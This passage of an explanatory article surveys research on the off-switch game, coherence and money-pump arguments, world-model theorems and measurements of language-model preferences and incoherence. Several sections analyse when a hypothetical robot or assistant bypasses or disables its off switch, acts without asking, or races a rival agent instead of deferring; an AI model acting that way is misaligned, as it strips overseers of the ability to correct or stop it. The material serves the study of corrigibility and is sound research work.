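If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average of 1 over both versions. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. This is the best they can do, so an assistant that wants only what a perfectly rational human wants will sometimes bypass the off switch.

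If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it could always ask, and the average would then be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, or she already knows it, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI always waits.

However, partly improving the human's information or the AI's ability to communicate can make the AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks before running code when the woman knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

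A robot with a little private knowledge can still do best by always deferring to the human. Suppose the human knows an action's base value, which is between −1 and 2. The action also carries either a bonus or a penalty of size d, with equal probability, and only the robot can see which. Under the best joint policy, the robot always waits for her decision if d is below about 0.41. Above that, it acts without asking whenever it sees a bonus.

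Garber and colleagues give two reasons to worry about these bypasses even though they raise the human's payoff. A model's payoff may leave out things the human cares about, and designers should know when an AI has a reason to avoid its off switch, whether or not shutdown would be good.

### Agents that would rather not ask

The proof treats the human's decision as free information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, provided it maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes's rule. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that AI agents may not meet these conditions. Agents whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or allows vague probabilities sometimes refuse free information, for instance because it might mislead them. An agent may also doubt that it will update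 correctly, because exact updating takes too much computation and any real machine can malfunction. Neth notes that any probability of updating wrongly, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

These objections do not affect the simplest version of the game. If the human is always right and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every possible value of U. Any agent that prefers an option that is never worse than the others will therefore wait, whether or not it maximizes expected utility.

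Caution can make deference more robust. Suppose a cautious robot values each option at the expected value of the worse of two independent outcomes. With U between −1 and 2, acting is worth 0 to this robot. It waits for the human if the human's error rate is below about 37%, and switches itself off if the rate is higher. Neth's concern about refusing information applies when the robot hears the human's answer and then decides for itself what to do.

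His objection about misleading answers applies in either case. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob thinks a hotel room is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking it is worth 40 on average, and asking her and doing as she says is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. If her answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. At 2%, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the room whatever she said. An agent can therefore value information, as Good's theorem implies it should, and still not defer.

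Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the game. Its appeal was that designers would not have to write down exactly what people want, because the robot would ask. But if answers can mislead, the robot's prior over people's preferences determines whether it asks, and that prior is presumably just as hard to get right. He also sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that AI will be safe. Strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real agents, while weak ones apply widely but prove little. He allows that some assumptions in between might work. No one seems to have answered the dilemma directly since.

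### Repeated questions, other sources and rivals

The original game, which is built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also assumes that the robot asks once, that asking has no downside, and that the human is the only source of information about U. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that deference can fail if asking has a downside or the game repeats, and suggest treating deference as a matter of degree.

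With U between −1 and 2, the robot will give up as much as 0.167 in utility to ask. Repetition does more to weaken its reason to defer. Suppose the robot proposes the same action every day to a perfectly rational human. Once she has approved it, the robot knows that U is not negative and gains nothing by asking again. It then has reason to stop if asking lowers utility at all or if she might make a mistake. If she errs 10% of the time, a single approval cuts the error rate the robot will tolerate from 20% to 2.7%. A robot that looks only at the next decision therefore stops asking after one approval.

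Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act. If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.625. The robot would do better to disable the switch and find out U for itself if doing so reduced its payoff by less than 0.042. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such sources as a condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

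Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether deference survives when there are several AI agents. It can fail because a rival may act first. Suppose each of two robots would defer to its own human if it were alone, but loses 0.3 if it waits while the other acts. If each expects the other to wait, both wait. If each expects the other to act, waiting is worth only 0.367 and acting is worth 0.5, so both act.

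### How much room each assumption leaves

The table shows how far each assumption can depart from the ideal, while the others stay ideal, before a robot stops waiting. It compares a robot that has real doubts about its plan to one that is about 95% sure the plan is good.

| Departure from the ideal | U between −1 and 2 | U between −0.1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the human decides wrongly | 20% | 0.25% |
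| Cost of asking | 0.167 | 0.0024 |
| Bonus or penalty that only the robot can see | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| Overestimate of U, if the human is almost never wrong | 1 | 0.1 |

All of these margins shrink to zero as the robot becomes sure that its action is harmless, so the result depends mainly on the robot's doubt about its own plan. If that doubt is large, the robot can still defer to a fairly unreliable human who lacks some of its information. As the doubt shrinks, smaller departures from any of the other assumptions are enough to end deference.

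Designers could widen the margins by making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. For example, if the human errs 30% of the time, a robot that is too unsure to act alone averages 0.417 by waiting, while acting is worth 0.5.

Some recent proposals give the AI a reason to defer that does not depend on its uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but adds utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits the AI's reward into five parts and ranks deference and access to the off switch above the reward for the task. It proves that if the AI learns each part with a small error and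 plans slightly less than optimally, the probability that it violates a safety property stays below a calculable bound. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually when the learning errors are small. But Carey's sign error was not small, and a similar error in the part of the reward that covers deference would give the AI a reason to resist the off switch.

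## Whether exploitation and competition push agents toward the ideal

Neth's objections to the off-switch game start from the possibility that AI agents will not maximize expected utility. Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to come close to doing so even if nobody designs them that way, because inconsistent agents lose out. Levine gives a current version of this argument, which runs roughly as follows.

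1. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, others can exploit it.
2. Developers correct agents that lose in this way, or competitors replace them.
3. So the agents that remain come closer and closer to maximizing expected utility.

If the argument works, the perfect maximizer is like the frictionless plane, a limit that real systems approach as they improve. We could then rely on the ideal without measuring any particular system.

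### A pump with three options

Suppose a software agent buys web hosting for a company. It prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. It has plan A and a budget of $10. For one cent each, a salesman offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A. Each swap gives the agent a plan it prefers, so it accepts all three and ends up with plan A again, three cents poorer. If the salesman keeps going, the agent will have spent its $10 after a thousand swaps. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955.

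An agent that looks ahead can escape this simple version. Suppose it knows that the salesman will make these three offers once each. It can work out that if it accepts B, it will then accept A, so the second offer amounts to plan A minus three cents. It prefers to keep C, so it stops after one swap, having paid one cent for a plan it likes better than its original one. A successful pump therefore has to work even on an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

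Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets himself this harder standard and goes through the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem one by one. He claims to have compelling pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity he has only something close to a pump. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it will pay a cent to remove any risk of a disaster, even a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may look foolish, but the agent gets something it wants each time it pays, so it never suffers a sure loss. The utilities in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* violate continuity in the same way, because no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. The threat of a sure loss therefore gives no reason to expect agents to lack such utilities.

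### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the theorems that writers on AI usually cite for the claim that others can exploit any agent that does not maximize expected utility. He found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. The Dutch book arguments are, since they describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Under the complete class theorem, any policy that does not maximize expected utility is worse than some other policy in some circumstances and better in none, but the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

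Completeness is the condition Thornley doubts most. An agent facing two options has to do something, but it can still lack a preference between them, either because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Only a preferential gap violates completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar.

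The usual money pump against such an agent starts by giving it the egg and a dollar. It can swap these for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and it has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it has lost a dollar for nothing. An agent that decides each swap by a coin toss makes both a quarter of the time.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. To follow the policy, the agent only needs to remember the options it has turned down. Thornley argues that if an agent knows what trades are coming and has transitive strict preferences, the policy never goes against its preferences and protects it from every pump aimed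 at completeness. He also argues that Gustafsson's pumps for the other conditions don't work on this agent, because they assume completeness.

In the comments on Thornley's article, a critic proved a small theorem of the kind Thornley said did not exist. It assumes we know how much an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other, and shows that if no loop of moves makes the agent pay to end up where it started, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent can have preferences without cycles and still not maximize expected utility. The critic replied that the set-up assumed completeness, as such set-ups often do, and that writers who leave this assumption out when they put a theorem into plain English are not making an error. By the end they agreed about the mathematics, and also that coherence arguments alone cannot show that advanced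 AI is dangerous.

A different reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to get rid of them. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat such an agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only if both agree. The table shows how much each likes three of the toppings.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
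| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 100 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 200 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, John's total is 400 and David's is 700. They could agree that John will allow all 100 swaps of the first kind and David half of the second kind, chosen at random. They would then eat anchovy as often as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 100 evenings, and each total would rise by 100. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences tend to commit to a complete set.

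The committee loses out partly because it judges each swap separately. If John and David knew both offers were coming on the same evening, they could plan to accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without changing their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are short-sighted when they trade and far-sighted when they make agreements. They suggest this fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. But a designer who can set the preferences can also choose to leave the gaps in them, perhaps because the gaps make the system easier to shut down.

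In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) describes an agent that looks ahead at all its available plans and follows an acceptable one, avoiding any plan that was worse than another when the agent started. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss, even when outcomes are uncertain.

Petersen also asks whether the agent's past choices will gradually narrow its options until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but he thinks this is harmless because it could have chosen either. He proves that the narrowing has a permanent limit if the agent meets options it had not imagined. A commenter on his article objects that his rule just moves all the narrowing to the first step.

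Both points seem right. The agent will look much like a consistent maximizer to anyone who watches it partway through a long task. But it still doesn't rank hay and water, despite the threat of exploitation, so we can't predict from its preferences which one it will choose at the start. The selection argument was supposed to make such predictions possible.

### Survival in markets and in nature

An inconsistency harms an agent only if someone or something exploits it. Committees that decide by majority vote can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if every member's ranking is consistent. Companies and parliaments have used majority votes for centuries, and competition hasn't eliminated them. Either few people manage to exploit these cycles, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

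Economists have long debated how far competition makes firms rational. In 1950 Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving the next day, though none of them chose that road for its petrol stations. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that behave very differently from profit maximizers soon go out of business, so economists can treat the survivors as maximizers.

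Alchian drew a weaker conclusion, that firms must make a profit to survive but need not make the largest possible profit. A firm competes only with its actual rivals, so competition can leave in place an inefficiency that all of them share.

Competition can even eliminate the more rational agent. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and players can bet any part of their money on heads at even odds each round. Ann knows the true chance and wants to maximize her expected winnings. Each dollar she bets returns $1.20 on average, so she bets everything each round. Her preferences and beliefs are coherent, but she has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Bob wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 55%, and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, so he bets a tenth of his money each round. After 100 rounds he typically has about four and a half times what he started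 with.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that markets can favour irrational investors over rational ones. Investors gain wealth relative to others if their bets make their money grow faster, and some rational investors have tastes that lead them to bet differently. The market favours people who bet as if they valued the logarithm of their wealth, whatever they actually want. This is not selection for coherence, because the rational investors who lose out can meet all the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

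In 2006 Blume and Easley found that traders with accurate beliefs drive out those with inaccurate ones, whatever their attitudes to risk, if traders can insure against every possible event, are equally patient, and live in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. Patience matters because each trader's long-run prospects depend on the logarithm of their discount factor minus the KL divergence between the truth and their beliefs. Suppose one trader knows that a coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another thinks heads has a 55% chance and has a discount factor of 0.96. Their scores are −0.051 and −0.046, so the mistaken trader ends up with the wealth. Blume and Easley also found that if traders cannot insure against everything, the market may fail to favour accurate beliefs even when traders are equally patient.

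Natural selection has had much longer to work than any market, and it does not always produce consistent choices either. In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal can choose intransitively while maximizing its fitness. This can happen if the available options are a clue to the animal's situation. For example, a bird might find seeds and berries together only in autumn, when it needs fat, and so take the seeds. It might find berries and insects together only in midsummer, when it needs water, and take the berries, and find insects and seeds together only in spring, when its chicks need protein, and take the insects. If an experimenter offered it all three pairs in one afternoon, it would choose seeds over berries, berries over insects, and insects over seeds.

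A theorist could make the bird's choices consistent by counting seeds in autumn and seeds in spring as different outcomes, although unlimited relabelling of this kind would make any behaviour consistent. Either way, selection shaped the bird's choices only for situations its ancestors met, and none of them met all three pairs in one afternoon, so nothing selected against the cycle.

### Removing one fault at a time

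Even if competition removes an agent's inconsistencies, it removes them one at a time, and an agent with fewer inconsistencies does not necessarily get results closer to the ideal agent's. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this point, the theory of the second best, which states that if something prevents a system from meeting one of the conditions for an optimum, then meeting the others is in general no longer best.

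Suppose a factory is the only maker of a product. The price is £12 minus £1 for each unit sold. Each unit costs £2 to make and causes £6 of pollution damage, which the factory doesn't pay for. The market therefore has two faults, monopoly and pollution. The monopolist restricts output to 5 units to keep the price up. Society gains £7.50 after subtracting production costs and pollution damage from the benefit to buyers. The table shows what happens if the government removes one fault or both.

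| Faults removed | Output | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | £7.50 |
| Monopoly only | 10 | −£10.00 |
| Pollution only, through a tax of £6 a unit | 2 | £6.00 |
| Both | 4 | £8.00 |

Removing either fault alone makes things worse, because the monopolist's low output was limiting the pollution. The result would be different if the faults did not interact. For example, an agent that stops paying three cents to end up where it started is three cents better off, whatever else is wrong with it.

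Carey's variant of the off-switch game shows how the same thing can happen in an AI system. Hard-coding the robot with the sign error to obey shutdown orders makes it sometimes act against its own estimate of what the human wants. This is a kind of inconsistency, but it leaves the human better off. Training that removed the inconsistency without correcting the sign would therefore make the robot more coherent and more harmful.

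### The best program for a limited machine

The ideal may also be the wrong target. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging programs instead of individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would score better in the same environment. Because such a program is usually very hard to find, they also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any program does on the original machine.

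The best program for a small machine can be inconsistent. Suppose a purchasing program chooses between two suppliers at a time. It has time to check only one fact per choice and has no memory of earlier choices. Suppliers A and B both list prices, B and C both list delivery times, and C and A both have customer ratings. Each comparison points to the better supplier 70% of the time, independently of the others. The program does best by following each comparison, which makes it right 70% of the time, but its three choices will form a cycle 21% of the time.

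A program for the same machine could always avoid cycles only by ignoring two of the three comparisons. For example, it might always choose A when A is available and compare only B with C. If it has no other information about A, its average accuracy falls to 57%. A salesman who discovered the first program's cycles could charge it some fees, but the company would still do better with the first program unless the fees exceeded the cost of the second program's extra mistakes.

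A larger machine removes this conflict. A program that could check all the facts for every supplier and combine them into one score would be more accurate and have no cycles. This supports the idea that more computing power brings agents closer to the ideal, but only on problems small enough for the machine to handle in full. On harder problems it has to take shortcuts again, and the best ones may also be inconsistent.

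Russell and Subramanian still use expected utility, but as the score a designer uses to compare programs. A program can score highest without calculating expected utilities or having preferences that a utility function could represent.

### What training rewards

Developers do most of the selection of AI agents, through training. The reward gives training an explicit objective, but training compares behaviours only by the rewards they earn in the situations that come up. Suppose that in one training episode in 10,000, a salesman takes three cents from an agent with cyclic preferences. Removing the cycle gains an average of 0.0003 cents an episode. If removing it also slows the agent, costing 0.01 cents in every episode, training will favour the cycle.

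Most training tasks also don't specify how to trade one task off against another. An agent may earn reward for fixing a bug in one episode and for writing a good summary in another. Each score ranks results within its own task, but no episode requires the agent to choose between a better summary and one fewer bug. Its preferences could be consistent within each task and undefined between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes building tool-like systems that are coherent in this local sense, and argues that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency.

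Some training does push towards complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that developers usually collect people's preferences by making them choose between two answers, without letting them say that the two are not comparable. The data therefore omits any gaps in the raters' preferences, and a program that turns these choices into a single score for each answer could not represent them. The resulting ranking is complete because of how the developers collected and modelled the data, not because someone exploited an agent with incomplete preferences.

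We also can't infer from a high reward which goal an agent has acquired. Levine cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues from the early 2020s, in which an agent learned a video game whose levels always had a coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so training didn't favor either goal.

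Developers could create the missing pressure. If an agent has to divide one budget among many tasks during training, inconsistent trade-offs between the tasks will lower its reward. Agents that buy and sell for their users are much like the victim of a money pump, because other people profit by finding their weaknesses. If developers retrain these agents on their trading losses, the selection argument should work fairly well for the kinds of trades the agents encounter.

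## What near-optimal performance implies, and whether capable models become more coherent

The selection argument infers from an agent's success that its preferences are consistent. Jonathan Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind infer knowledge from success. They have proved that an agent must have learned how its world works if it performs close to optimally in enough different situations, and that we can reconstruct much of this knowledge from its choices.

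### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change. Suppose a program predicts whether parts from a factory line will pass inspection, and scores a point for each correct prediction. To find the pass rate from the predictions alone, we mix in parts that are certain to fail, tell the program what share of the total they make up, and raise that share until it switches from predicting "pass" to "fail". An optimal program switches when half of all the parts will pass. If this happens when 37.5% are certain to fail, the other 62.5% must supply all the parts that pass, so their pass rate is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

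A program that scores within 0.01 points per prediction of the best score may switch slightly too early or too late, so our estimate lies between 0.792 and 0.808. If the program can fall short by up to 0.1, the estimate lies between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small shortfalls, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The method also recovers which things cause which. Fires and fire alarms usually occur together, but a program that has learned only this can't predict whether there is a fire when someone presses the alarm's test button. To keep predicting well in such cases, it must have learned that fires set off alarms and not the other way around. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

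Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the world that determines its score, which suits a forecaster but not a robot. *General agents contain world models* covers agents whose actions change the world, using the bounded agent defined by a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n. The method is to offer this agent two goals that it cannot pursue together and observe which one it chooses.

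For example, suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door, which then closes by itself. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most k times in 50 presses, or that it opens more than k times. If the agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 44 and "at most k" from 45 onwards, the door probably opens about 45 times in 50 presses, so each press works with a probability of about 0.9. Mistakes by the agent make this estimate only slightly less precise. Even if δ is 0.4, the agent must still choose the likelier goal for every k except 44 and 45, where the two goals are closest to equally likely.

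In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. The estimate recovered from the agent's choices differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.9, δ is 0.2 and n is 51, the error is at most 0.067. The limit is the same if δ is 0.9 and n is 401. So an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long tasks must know its world to within the same error as one that achieves 80% of it on shorter tasks. For nearly optimal agents with a large n, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n, which is faster than this formula implies.

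The theorem requires the agent to meet its standard on every goal the method uses, but a real agent might do well on most of them and very badly on a few. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error shrank at the rate the theorem would predict.

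Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Suppose such an agent wants a lamp to light at the next step and presses the left button instead of the right one. If the agent is perfect, the left button is at least as likely to light the lamp, but the chances could be 90% and 10%, or 3% and 2%. The paper proves that watching such an agent can't give a useful limit on any single probability, because the agent can choose perfectly without knowing the probabilities.

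The theorem also allows for ignorance of rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.2 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.007. The agent could then act as if a one-in-a-thousand accident were impossible, or as if its probability were one in 125. If such an accident would be a disaster, an agent could do well on nearly every task and still be dangerously wrong about its probability.

The 2025 proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world and to agents that randomize. It also proves that somewhat less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct a model. These results count against the view that agents can behave intelligently without representing the world, which the roboticist Rodney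 Brooks made famous in 1991. They do not show that an agent uses the recoverable model to plan, since the proofs concern only what can be inferred from its choices.

### What the theorems leave open

None of this shows what an agent wants. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a world model and a policy, and Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal. Any two of the three help to determine the third, but a world model alone is compatible with any goal. For example, someone who knows which doses of a drug cure and which kill could use that knowledge for either purpose.

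The bounded agent also has to pursue whatever goal we give it. A system that ignored our instructions and followed its own goal would fail most of our tests. Its δ would be close to 1, and we could learn almost nothing from the theorem about what it knew. We can therefore treat good test results as evidence of knowledge without treating poor ones as evidence of ignorance.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well we can predict an agent's behaviour in a new setting when we already know its goal. They assume that the agent always takes the best action according to its beliefs, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where we observed it.

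In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, and blood pressure influences whether patients recover. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. The table shows the recovery rates under two sets of beliefs the system might hold, both of which fit everything we have observed.

| | Original patients | With the second drug, first set of beliefs | With the second drug, second set of beliefs |
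|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The system chooses B if it holds the first set of beliefs and A if it holds the second. We can't tell which it holds because only 40% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure. Treatment A worked for half of that group and treatment B for all of it. We don't know how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were healthy, so B's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the unknown group would have been too small to change the order, and we could be certain that the system would choose B.

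Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for when observers can rule out a decision. Their result is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which requires observing the agent under a very wide range of changes to recover a causal model. Companies usually test an AI system in a limited range of settings, so their position is closer to that of the observers in the medical example. The system in that example is already perfectly optimal, so making a real system closer to optimal would not remove the uncertainty.

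### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Since knowledge doesn't determine goals, some researchers have tried to measure the preferences of AI systems directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and made each model choose the outcome it preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

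They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, giving each outcome an average utility and a variance because the models did not always answer the same way. If one outcome's average is 1 higher than another's, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The better such utilities predict the answers, the more coherent the preferences.

Utilities fit the models' preferences steadily better as the models got larger. Preference cycles fell to below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The models could have failed this test, because the utilities depend only on the listed outcomes. The result therefore doesn't follow trivially from the fact that any behaviour maximizes something.

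Larger models also came closer to expected utility theory when the options were gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In another test, Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the likely final results could explain a model's preferences between starting situations. The likely results explained these preferences better in larger models. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models were taking account of which situations lead to which results.

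Consistent answers are weaker evidence of values than they may appear. A program that always preferred whichever description came first in the alphabet would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would fit its answers perfectly. To test whether the fitted utilities relate to what models do, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but a perfect maximizer would score 100%. These answers are also only statements, and a model may act differently when it has a task to complete.

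The design also can't show whether preferences are complete in the sense that matters to Thornley's argument. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but they required the models to choose, and an agent that can't compare two outcomes will still name one if it has to. To distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, researchers would have to improve one option slightly, such as by adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg, and see whether the answers shift.

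A cycle rate just under 1% still leaves many inconsistent preferences. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles, and a salesman could exploit the model with any one of them.

One trend goes against the ideal. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to five years later. Larger models increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly, as it tends to for humans. Suppose an agent divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. Offered $1,000 now or $1,400 in six months, it takes the $1,000, because the later payment is worth only $875 to it. If both payments are two years further away, they are worth $294 and $350, so it prefers to wait for the $1,400. Once the two years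 have passed, it will take the $1,000 instead. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage each month never reverses its choice just because time has passed.

Mazeika and colleagues instead emphasize that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. Their experiment measured delays only from the present, so it didn't test whether a model would reverse its choice later. But if the models kept using the same curve, they would be getting more consistent within one set of questions and less consistent over time.

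### Failing the same way or a different way each time

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still be erratic when it tries to bring them about. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the variance share of error (the variance divided by this total) "incoherence", though it isn't directly related to the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

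The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise even as its bias and variance both fall. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1. An early model averages 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.01, so its error is 0.10 and the variance share is 10%. A later model averages about 0.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Its squared bias is 0.001 and its variance is 0.004, so its error is only 0.005, but the variance share is 80%. The later model is more accurate and steadier, but its variance share is higher because its squared bias fell by a factor of 90 while its variance fell by a factor of only 2.5.

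The main experiments, from the summer of 2025, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to fix real software bugs, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they want to survive. For the bug fixes, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed.

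Longer reasoning went with a higher variance share for every model and kind of task. Harder questions could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had a clearly higher variance share than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share, except for Sonnet 4.

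On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next step of an optimizer searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The surface curved fifty times more sharply in some directions than in others. Each trained network then took a long series of steps on its own. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

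Averaging several attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. With the later model from the example above, averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance from 0.004 to 0.0005 and its share of the error from 80% to 33%. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's attempts, the variance fell as expected. But an agent usually can't average several attempts at a task once it has deleted a file or sent a payment.

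Hägele and colleagues inferred from these results that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a goal their developers mistakenly trained into them, and they think research on that problem has become relatively more important.

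### Three objections to the variance share

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects mainly to how the paper defines incoherence. A model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would count as almost totally incoherent, though it would hardly ever fail. The definition would also rate a rock that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that the small transformers were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about capable systems that pursue the wrong goal. It adds that in most of the experiments, variance's share of the error stayed the same or fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 models, that share fell for four out of five groups of questions and rose slightly only for the hardest.

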